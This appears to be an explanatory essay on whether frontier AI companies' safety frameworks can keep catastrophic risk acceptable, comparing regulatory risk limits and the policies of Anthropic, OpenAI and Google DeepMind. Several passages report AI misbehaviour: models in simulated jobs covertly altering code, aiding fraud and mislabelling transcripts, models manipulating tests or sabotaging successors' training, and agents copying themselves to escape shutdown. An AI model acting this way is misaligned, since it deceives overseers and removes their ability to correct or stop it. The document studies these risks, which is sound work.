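# Can frontier AI companies' safety practices bring catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level?

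## What are frontier AI companies trying to prevent, and how?

Frontier AI companies, or frontier developers, train AI models at or near the limit of what current models can do. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a program uses to produce text, code or images. The company adjusts the weights during training until the output is useful. The word "frontier" got a semi-official meaning in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, applies the word to general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced existing models.

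Much of the concern is about AI agents. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's servers, that works in a loop. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until it finishes or a person stops it. Where a chatbot would return an answer to a question, an agent may work on it for hours, write and run programs, and start other agents.

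Catastrophic risk means the chance of very large harm, such as thousands of deaths or worse. Companies set the threshold differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) uses the term only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and leaves legal definitions to separate compliance documents. A safety framework is a published policy of this kind, which explains how a company identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

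### Three routes to catastrophe

Each company has its own list of dangers, but the lists overlap a good deal. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The dangers listed most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind grouped its dangers under misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, three headings that cover most of what the other companies assess.

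Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause large-scale harm. Biological and chemical weapons are near the top of most lists because scarce expertise has been a main obstacle to making them, and a model can supply expertise. Companies track this danger with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's safety framework calls for stronger protection. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared had two for these weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, with the right equipment attached, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new agent without human help. Companies differ on cyberattacks. Most 2025 frameworks covered them, including Anthropic's,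 but Anthropic's July 2026 policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks.

Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims, or use means, that its developers did not intend. It can look mundane. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed frontier models in simulated high-stakes jobs and found that some covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions. The scenarios were artificial, so they show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do in ordinary work. Anthropic's threshold for this risk covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately capable of acting autonomously and stealthily. The harm would be indirect, through sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

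Automated AI research, the last of the three, is dangerous mainly because it may make the other two, and every other dangerous capability, arrive sooner. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress could double for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one, so the yearly gain is squared rather than doubled. If a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, a ninefold gain, doubling the pace would produce a gain of about 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expects of future models. One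 day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider its newest released model, taken alone, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

### The question of control

In cases of misuse, a person asks the model to do something harmful, and the company can act against that person by refusing the request, filtering the answer, closing the account, or protecting the model's weights from theft. With a misaligned model, the danger comes from a system the company itself is running, often with permissions its own staff granted. Preventing harm then depends on whether people would notice the problem and could still stop or correct the system. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct it.

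METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) illustrates the risk with AI agents that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. Such agents might be impractical to shut down if even a small number of humans supported them. METR has since used the term "rogue deployment" for agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Automated research affects control less directly. If research moves twice as fast, a company has half the time to build a safeguard before the next model needs it. AI systems also take over research work from people, including the work of judging whether AI systems are safe. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may then be responsible for much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and that assessors should consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

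Public release matters most for misuse, because outsiders cannot misuse a model unless they can access or steal it. The other two dangers begin earlier, with internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models for its own work, often before release. A model working inside an AI company may be able to tamper with the training of its successors and with the results that people use to judge their safety. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage to come mostly from internal deployment. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the catastrophic risk from the company's models. For misalignment that the company knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts, the report rates catastrophic harm through customers' use as unlikely compared with harm through the company's own use. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, also requires safeguards during development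 once a model reaches the highest level, "Critical", whatever the company's plans for release.

A company could therefore withhold its most capable model from the public and still face most of the risk of losing control of it.

### From training to release

A garden swimming pool can illustrate the basic vocabulary of risk. The pool is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm. A fence, a self-closing gate and an adult on watch are safeguards. Residual risk is the chance that a child drowns despite the safeguards, because someone propped the gate open or looked away. The owner's risk tolerance is the highest residual risk they would accept. The pool's marginal risk is how much it adds to the existing risk of drowning in a neighbourhood that already has an unfenced canal.

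With AI, the hazard is what a model can do, and safeguards include anything that makes harm less likely or less severe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but argues that the right choices can make them very small. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and Anthropic's policy accounts for the possibility that AI systems will increasingly detect and manipulate tests.

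The steps below are in rough order for a typical new model. Companies order and name their safeguards differently, and several steps overlap or repeat.

1. Alignment training comes after the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers train it further, on examples and graded answers, to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and behave honestly; Anthropic publishes a "Constitution" that describes the result it wants.
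2. Isolation limits what a model can reach while people train and test it. Engineers run its agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with restricted routes to outside systems, and security staff restrict access to the weights.
3. Capability tests measure the hazard, for example by checking whether novices get further with a weapons-related task when they have the model's help. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, which is easy to get wrong: Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts.
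4. In a safety review, senior staff compare the test results with the framework's thresholds and decide whether to go ahead, first with internal use and later with release. Some companies set out their reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
5. Monitoring begins once people use the model, inside the company or outside. Automated classifiers, often themselves AI models, block some requests and actions on the spot and search the records of others afterwards.
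6. Release limits determine who gets which abilities. On 9 November 2026, as Observer reported in *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic released one underlying model in two variants, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and offered Mythos to vetted organisations through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research.
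7. Incident response covers what gets through. Staff may fix a filter that users have learned to evade (a "jailbreak"), restrict access, withdraw the model or retrain it.

These steps protect against some of the three dangers better than others. Release limits and jailbreak filters restrict what outsiders can do with a model. To protect against a misaligned model in use inside the company, the company relies on alignment training, isolation, internal monitoring and review before internal use. The people who operate all four safeguards work for the company that wants to use the model. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to work with some.

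### Where the policies came from

The written frameworks date from 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties about responsible scaling policies, in which a developer specifies which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up its systems until those protections improve. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR explained the general idea and named five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response (including readiness to pause) and accountability. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It edited that passage a month later, after readers worried that it would give the opposite impression.

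Anthropic modelled its first policy on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left level 4 and above undefined. Each level brought stricter requirements, and the company would have to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet them in time. Anthropic compared the scheme to how cars and aircraft are tested before sale. That comparison is somewhat generous, because Anthropic wrote its own standards, while regulators write many of those that cars and aircraft must meet.

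Safety frameworks began as one company's experiment and became an industry norm at the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China, promised to publish one by the next summit, in France. Each would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and would continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. AGORA's copy of the text gives no figure for any threshold and leaves the choice to the companies, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The governments had no figure either. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that 27 nations at the same summit agreed to develop shared thresholds in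 the future. By December 2025 four more companies had signed, but six of the original sixteen, including IBM, Mistral AI and Zhipu, were still missing from METR's list of published frameworks.

The word "acceptable" comes from the frameworks and the commentary on them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, describes its required safeguards as a means to bring risk down to "acceptable levels". OpenAI refers instead to risk that it has "sufficiently" minimised. METR, reviewing all twelve frameworks in 2025, defined them as protocols that keep risk "at an acceptable level". None of these passages attaches a probability to the phrase. The frameworks specify capability thresholds and, to varying degrees, the safeguards required at each threshold, but not how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place. Each company has judged for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable,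 and the terms of that judgement have changed. Anthropic had committed to reaching acceptable levels for its own models whatever its competitors did, but it withdrew that commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

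## What would an acceptable level of catastrophic risk be?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works have long had to decide how much risk of disaster may remain after safeguards are in place. Many use a risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found no clear limits of this kind at AI companies, which relied on capability thresholds instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process, in which an organisation first chooses its criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates the risk and compares it with those criteria.

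### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would have one such failure in about 330,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 airliners would have one roughly every 33 years. AI has no obvious counterpart to the flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over 12 months, but note that a plot to build a biological weapon may take several years and so fall outside the count.

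The UK nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to any one member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the same two figures in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which explains how it makes decisions. HSE chose one in a million because it is tiny compared with the ordinary risk of dying, which averages about one in a hundred a year over a lifetime. HSE would rule out an activity above the upper limit whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. The upper limit rarely matters, because risks in most industries are far below it. In the late 1990s, for example, the yearly risk of death from domestic and other gas use was about one in 1.5 million.

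If a risk falls between the two limits, the operator must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that goes back to a British law of 1974. The operator has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the harm it prevents, so even a safeguard that costs somewhat more than it saves is required.

The arithmetic is simple when people can estimate the numbers. Suppose a chemical site has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people, and a new valve would halve that chance. Over 20 years, the valve prevents 0.1 deaths on average (100 deaths × 1 in 20,000 × 20 years). *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn HSE document for inspectors of major chemical sites, valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, which makes the valve worth £165,000. The guidance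 also mentions a suggested multiplier of up to 10 for risks near the upper limit. With a multiplier of 10, the operator must fit the valve unless it costs more than £1.65 million.

ALARP is harder to apply to AI because the possible harm is so large. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. It notes that if analysts treat the severity as infinite, even a negligible chance of catastrophe dominates an ordinary risk assessment, and it offers ALARP as a way to ease the problem. But ALARP helps only if somebody puts a finite value on the harm. If the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of making it slightly less likely, and no cost is ever grossly disproportionate. Even a finite value can justify very large spending. At HSE's 2008 figure, 8 billion lives are worth about £13 quadrillion, so a measure that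 cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would justify spending £13 billion before any multiplier.

HSE expects operators to follow authoritative good practice whatever their risk estimates are. For a chemical plant, established standards define most of that practice, but frontier AI developers have much less to follow. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier systems and cover narrower ones.

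### Lower limits for bigger accidents

A limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people could die at once. If AI had a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's annual risk would be exactly at HSE's boundary for "broadly acceptable", but the expected death toll would still be large. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculates that releasing a single model with a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths.

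HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. If an accident at a major industrial site could kill 50 people or more, HSE regards the risk as intolerable when the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The criterion came from a study of Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study's reports, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

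To extend this to accidents of other sizes, HSE's guidance for chemical sites uses the assumption that the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often. Deaths multiplied by permitted frequency then always equals 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. For 10,000 deaths the limit is 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million a year. For 8 billion deaths it is 0.01 ÷ 8 billion, or about one in 800 billion a year. Risk becomes intolerable at these limits. HSE assumes that it becomes broadly acceptable only at a level a hundred times lower, which is one in 100 million a year for 10,000 deaths.

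Some regulators are more averse to large accidents. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so the permitted frequency is a hundred times lower for an accident that kills ten times as many people. The table extends both rules to the same four sizes of event.

| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit from HSE's criterion | Yearly limit from the Dutch rule |
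|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

The limits that regulators use also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on industry and country.

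The figure for 10,000 deaths extrapolates from HSE's criterion by a factor of 200 and falls within the range that regulators work with. The figure for 8 billion extrapolates by a factor of 160 million, and there are good reasons to distrust it. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, a loss that a count of present deaths leaves out, so the limit may need to be stricter. But AI, unlike a chemical works on the Thames, might help to prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics, and a limit strict enough to rule it out could leave humanity in more danger overall.

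### How large is a catastrophe?

Which row of the table applies to AI depends on what people mean by "catastrophe", and definitions differ by a factor of hundreds. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets the level at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs and calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary". California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a much lower level, covering a single incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The UK government's register of national risks is in between, at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that developers have no standard numerical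 definition.

A lower probability threshold isn't necessarily stricter, because it may apply to a deadlier accident. HSE's rule would let a company cause an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years, but one that kills 10,000 only once in a million years. A company that reports "a 1% chance of catastrophe" tells the public very little unless it also says how many deaths it means and over what period.

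Some writers think extinction shouldn't dominate so much of the public argument. In a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers sceptical of most predictions of AI doom point out that a nuclear war started with the help of AI would be unthinkable even if humanity survived it. They would judge AI safety by catastrophes of that kind. This makes sense for setting limits too, because pandemics, wars and industrial disasters have left records from which to estimate at least some of the steps towards a very large loss of life, whereas nobody has seen a human extinction.

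### Weighing risk against benefit

The limits so far all cap harm, but economists often prefer to ask how much risk the benefits are worth. Charles Jones of Stanford University does this for extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his calculation, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. People can switch AI off for good whenever they like, which ends the risk and lets them keep the income they have gained. Jones asks how long they should use it.

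After T years, the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk, and consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Jones multiplies the chance of survival by the well-being, u(c), that people get from consumption c, and looks for the T that makes the product largest. The answer is to stop when

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ.

Here u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption, so the left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive matters as much as before. The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. So people should keep using AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years' worth of consumption.

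The result then depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), people should run AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction over that time. If each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. The table shows the results of applying the formula above to both cases at three levels of yearly risk.

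| Yearly risk of extinction | Every doubling adds the same | Each doubling adds half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% total risk | 11 years, 5% total risk |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 4% total risk |
| 2% | never use AI | never use AI |

Lowering AI's yearly risk raises the total risk that people should accept, because they then use AI for longer. A small increase in yearly risk can change the best choice from using AI for decades to not using it at all. If AI brings 10% growth, people should never start using it if the yearly risk is above about 1.7% (10% ÷ 6). With only 2% growth, the cut-off is about 0.3%.

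Jones also considers that AI might lengthen lives. This raises the tolerable risk a great deal, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone with 40 years left who could gain another 40, and who valued every year equally, would break even at a 50% chance of immediate death. The calculation can therefore support almost any policy, depending on growth, risk and how much people value extra wealth, and nobody knows what the growth or risk will be.

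HSE's more basic objection to any purely utilitarian test is that it sets no upper bound on acceptable risk. It holds that society finds some risks unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. Few people would call a one in three chance of extinction acceptable just because the survivors would be 55 times richer, as in the 40-year case.

### Consent, future people and delay

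Jones's calculation treats humanity as one person who takes the risk and gets the gains. In reality, a few companies decide whether to take the risk, their owners and customers get much of the benefit early, and everyone shares the danger. Häggström compares this to a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, although the driver, unlike the companies, asks his passengers first.

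Häggström rejects applying medicine's standard of individual informed consent to AI, because giving every individual a veto would block any project that affects many people, including most of those that made the world richer. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. He sees nothing like that at present. His argument doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, but it undercuts a company that defends its own chosen level by pointing to benefits for the world.

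People not yet born cannot vote or consent, and Jones's simple calculation leaves them out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that 10^16 people, or ten million billion, could live on Earth in the future. On that estimate, a one in a million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the present population. Häggström has some sympathy with this reasoning but now considers it an impractical detour, since the people alive today are reason enough for caution. He is also wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, because doing so can justify nearly anything.

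Jones's simple version also leaves out the option of building AI later and more safely. Suppose that launching a powerful system now carries a one-off 2% risk of extinction, and that an extra year of safety work would halve it. Take someone with 40 years to live, 10% growth after launch and Jones's value of life. If every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, this person loses the equivalent of about 4 years of present consumption from a year's delay and gains about 3.2 from the lower risk, so waiting is slightly worse. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the loss is about 1 and the gain 2.7, so waiting is clearly better. The case for waiting is much stronger for later generations, who would lose one year's growth from a delay but everything from extinction. These results assume that the extra year would halve the risk, which depends on how people used it and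 on whether their competitors waited too.

### Figures for AI

A few people have proposed numbers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested that the risk of human extinction from AI should be no more than about one in 100 million a year, which amounts to about 80 expected deaths a year worldwide. That limit is strict by most standards, but it is some 8,000 times looser than the one obtained by extending HSE's criterion to all of humanity.

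Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, is far more permissive. As Häggström recounts, Aaronson would not halt AI development over a risk of extinction below 2%, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might help to avert them. Aaronson calls this limit his "Faust parameter". It covers AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A limit for each model or company is therefore inadequate without a limit on their combined risk.

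Koessler and colleagues propose no figure. They set out the choices that anybody who wants one would have to make:

- The limit must specify which events it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and now allow 100 in a million for all three combined. A company that assesses biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control separately should likewise make sure that the limits add up to something tolerable.
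- It must specify the baseline, meaning whether to count all the risk or only the marginal risk. Where only the increase counts, it should be in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from sharks.
- Whoever sets it must decide how much weight to give to benefits and to the cost of safeguards.
- Finally, they need a margin for error, which should be wider where the harm is larger or irreversible.

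### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

A limit is useful only if someone can estimate whether the risk is above or below it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that nobody can do this for extinction from AI, as they explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can justify their estimates of car accident risk with past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out a species like ours, and the proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are remote. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids with physics and a record of many small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI develops or how people might lose control of it. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings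 dressed up as numbers".

The judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, but few changed their minds. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records on other questions. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

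Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which forecasters to believe. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second badly overstates rare dangers, but such events are so rare that, under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of telling the two apart. A community of forecasters could exaggerate the risk of extinction a thousandfold without noticeably hurting its scores. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including a negligible one, and to reject restrictions on AI development. They reposted their essay in 2026 with a new introduction, where they maintain that current estimates are no more rigorous than earlier ones.

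Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3% carries no authority of its own. But the same objection applies to a reassuring estimate such as one in 100 million, and a company that calls its risk acceptable needs some grounds for doing so. The dispute is then over who must prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want governments to restrict people's freedom. Häggström puts it on developers, who should show before release that the risk is small. British practice at chemical sites is closer to Häggström's view, since the operator has to demonstrate that its precautions are sufficient. A frontier company resembles that operator more than a private citizen, because it creates the hazard and knows most about it. Narayanan and Kapoor also direct their objection at public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions.

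A rough estimate can still show that a risk exceeds a limit if the gap is wide enough. The experienced forecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year, roughly 5,000 times Russell's limit. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would be well above the limit. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about rare events, the estimate could be 10,000 times too high, which would put the risk below the limit. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the risk is unacceptable, but it does show that anyone who wants to meet a limit like Russell's needs much better evidence than expert opinion.

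A limit can also help a company decide how strong its safeguards should be. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly in this way for now. The company picks a tolerable risk, traces the steps by which a model could cause the harm, and works out which capabilities and safeguards would keep the risk below the limit. In an invented example, a company wants to keep the added chance of a biological attack with 10,000 deaths below one in a million a year. It assumes that ten groups a year will try, and that the unprotected model would raise each group's chance of success by one in a thousand. Without safeguards, the added risk is about one in a hundred, so the safeguards would have to prevent all but one in 10,000 of the additional successful attacks. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but a filter that stops 95% would still leave the risk above the limit, and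 the company would know that before building it.

Timing also matters, because a company under commercial pressure can always find reasons after the tests to call the remaining risk acceptable. That is harder if it published its limit beforehand. Koessler and colleagues point out that a firm limit also tempts the company to produce low risk estimates. They suggest assigning different steps of the estimate to different assessors, so that no one person can adjust the final answer, or having regulators check the estimates. They also suggest that exceeding the limit could trigger a report to the board or the regulator, or another round of tests, since the estimates are too weak to be the only basis for deciding whether a model goes ahead.

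### Who may set the level?

The people who would die in an AI catastrophe did not choose the risk, and most of them have no dealings with the companies that create it. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limit on risk, because companies do not bear most of the harm. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, calls for structured public deliberation on acceptable failure rates, arguing that neither engineers nor self-certification can settle them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also writes that acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit require "inclusive public discourse".

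Canvey Island is a modest example of how this can work. Specialists estimated the risk, elected politicians debated it, and ministers took responsibility for a judgement that was later expressed as a number. The people at risk lived in the country whose parliament held the debate. With AI, the harm could occur anywhere, so a limit set in Washington or Sacramento would also affect the risk to people in Lagos and Jakarta, who had no vote on it. International limits, such as the shared thresholds that governments agreed in Seoul to develop, would be fairer but would take longer to negotiate.

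Public bodies can also set the wrong limit. A government may want the economic or military benefits of AI enough to set a lax one, or may set an impossibly strict one without saying what evidence would show compliance. But voters can remove a government, and courts can make it give reasons. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, no major jurisdiction had set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI by April 2026.

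## What have the companies promised to do?

With no public limit to meet, each company decides for itself how much danger is too much, and its safety framework describes how it plans to decide. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025 and appears to still be in force as of early December 2026, although the company promised to "evolve" it in an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and xAI had a framework by October 2025.

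The companies can rewrite these documents. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose each change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic has to publish the new text and a log of what changed by the day the new version takes effect.

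### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI picked them because each could plausibly lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also wants to track an ability only if it can measure that ability and if the harm was out of reach with older tools and would be either immediate or impossible to repair.

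Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compare the scores with levels they set beforehand. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group considers both the scores and the quality of the tests, and can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs closer study, such as a laboratory trial. For a model at "High", staff write another report listing each way the harm could happen, the safeguard against it and the evidence that the safeguard works. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

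Anthropic's main document is now the risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision, both on the assessment and on any training or release that depends on it. The board and the Trust are told afterwards. Their approval is needed only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Since April 2026, the Trust can also order an outside review of a report. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but, like OpenAI's advisory group, they cannot stop a release.

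Anthropic's policy addresses internal deployment mostly by requiring disclosure. A risk report must cover any internal model that could pose a significantly greater danger from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. That includes, at a minimum, models doing large-scale research fully on their own. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may be in use during that time.

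OpenAI's framework requires more in advance. A model that reaches "High" in cybersecurity needs protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees use it for practical work, and another before release. According to the post, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" take part in these decisions, which leaves open who decides when they don't.

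### The same danger in three frameworks

Automated AI research is a good case for comparing the companies on loss of control because all three cover it. OpenAI warns that a system could improve itself too quickly for the company to keep it under human control.

Anthropic's threshold, described earlier, is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, or models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. It gives the example of moving from its model o1 to the successor, o3, in four weeks. If automation tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic's threshold would be crossed, but OpenAI's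 speed test would not yet be met.

Anthropic has had trouble with this definition. In July 2026 it ruled out counting cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles leave the overall pace unchanged, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration. The choice is defensible, but it means AI systems could take over most of the research without triggering the pace test if progress got harder at the same time.

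The companies differ more on what happens next. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical" standard. Anthropic promises to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also promises to test its models' behaviour systematically, fund unconventional research on security, and publish risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. Google DeepMind recommends levels of security for its models, but expects these to be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

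| | Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where loss of control comes in | Automated AI research; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | AI self-improvement; misalignment as a source of risk in other categories | Machine learning research; misalignment |
| What the company does at its threshold | Carries out its own safety plan and reports on the risk | Halts development until it has specified "Critical" safeguards | Applies mitigations, including recommended security levels |
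| How competitors matter | It must delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all relevant rivals are demonstrably safe | It may relax safeguards if a rival's are weaker, under conditions | It may relax security if similar public models have weaker security |

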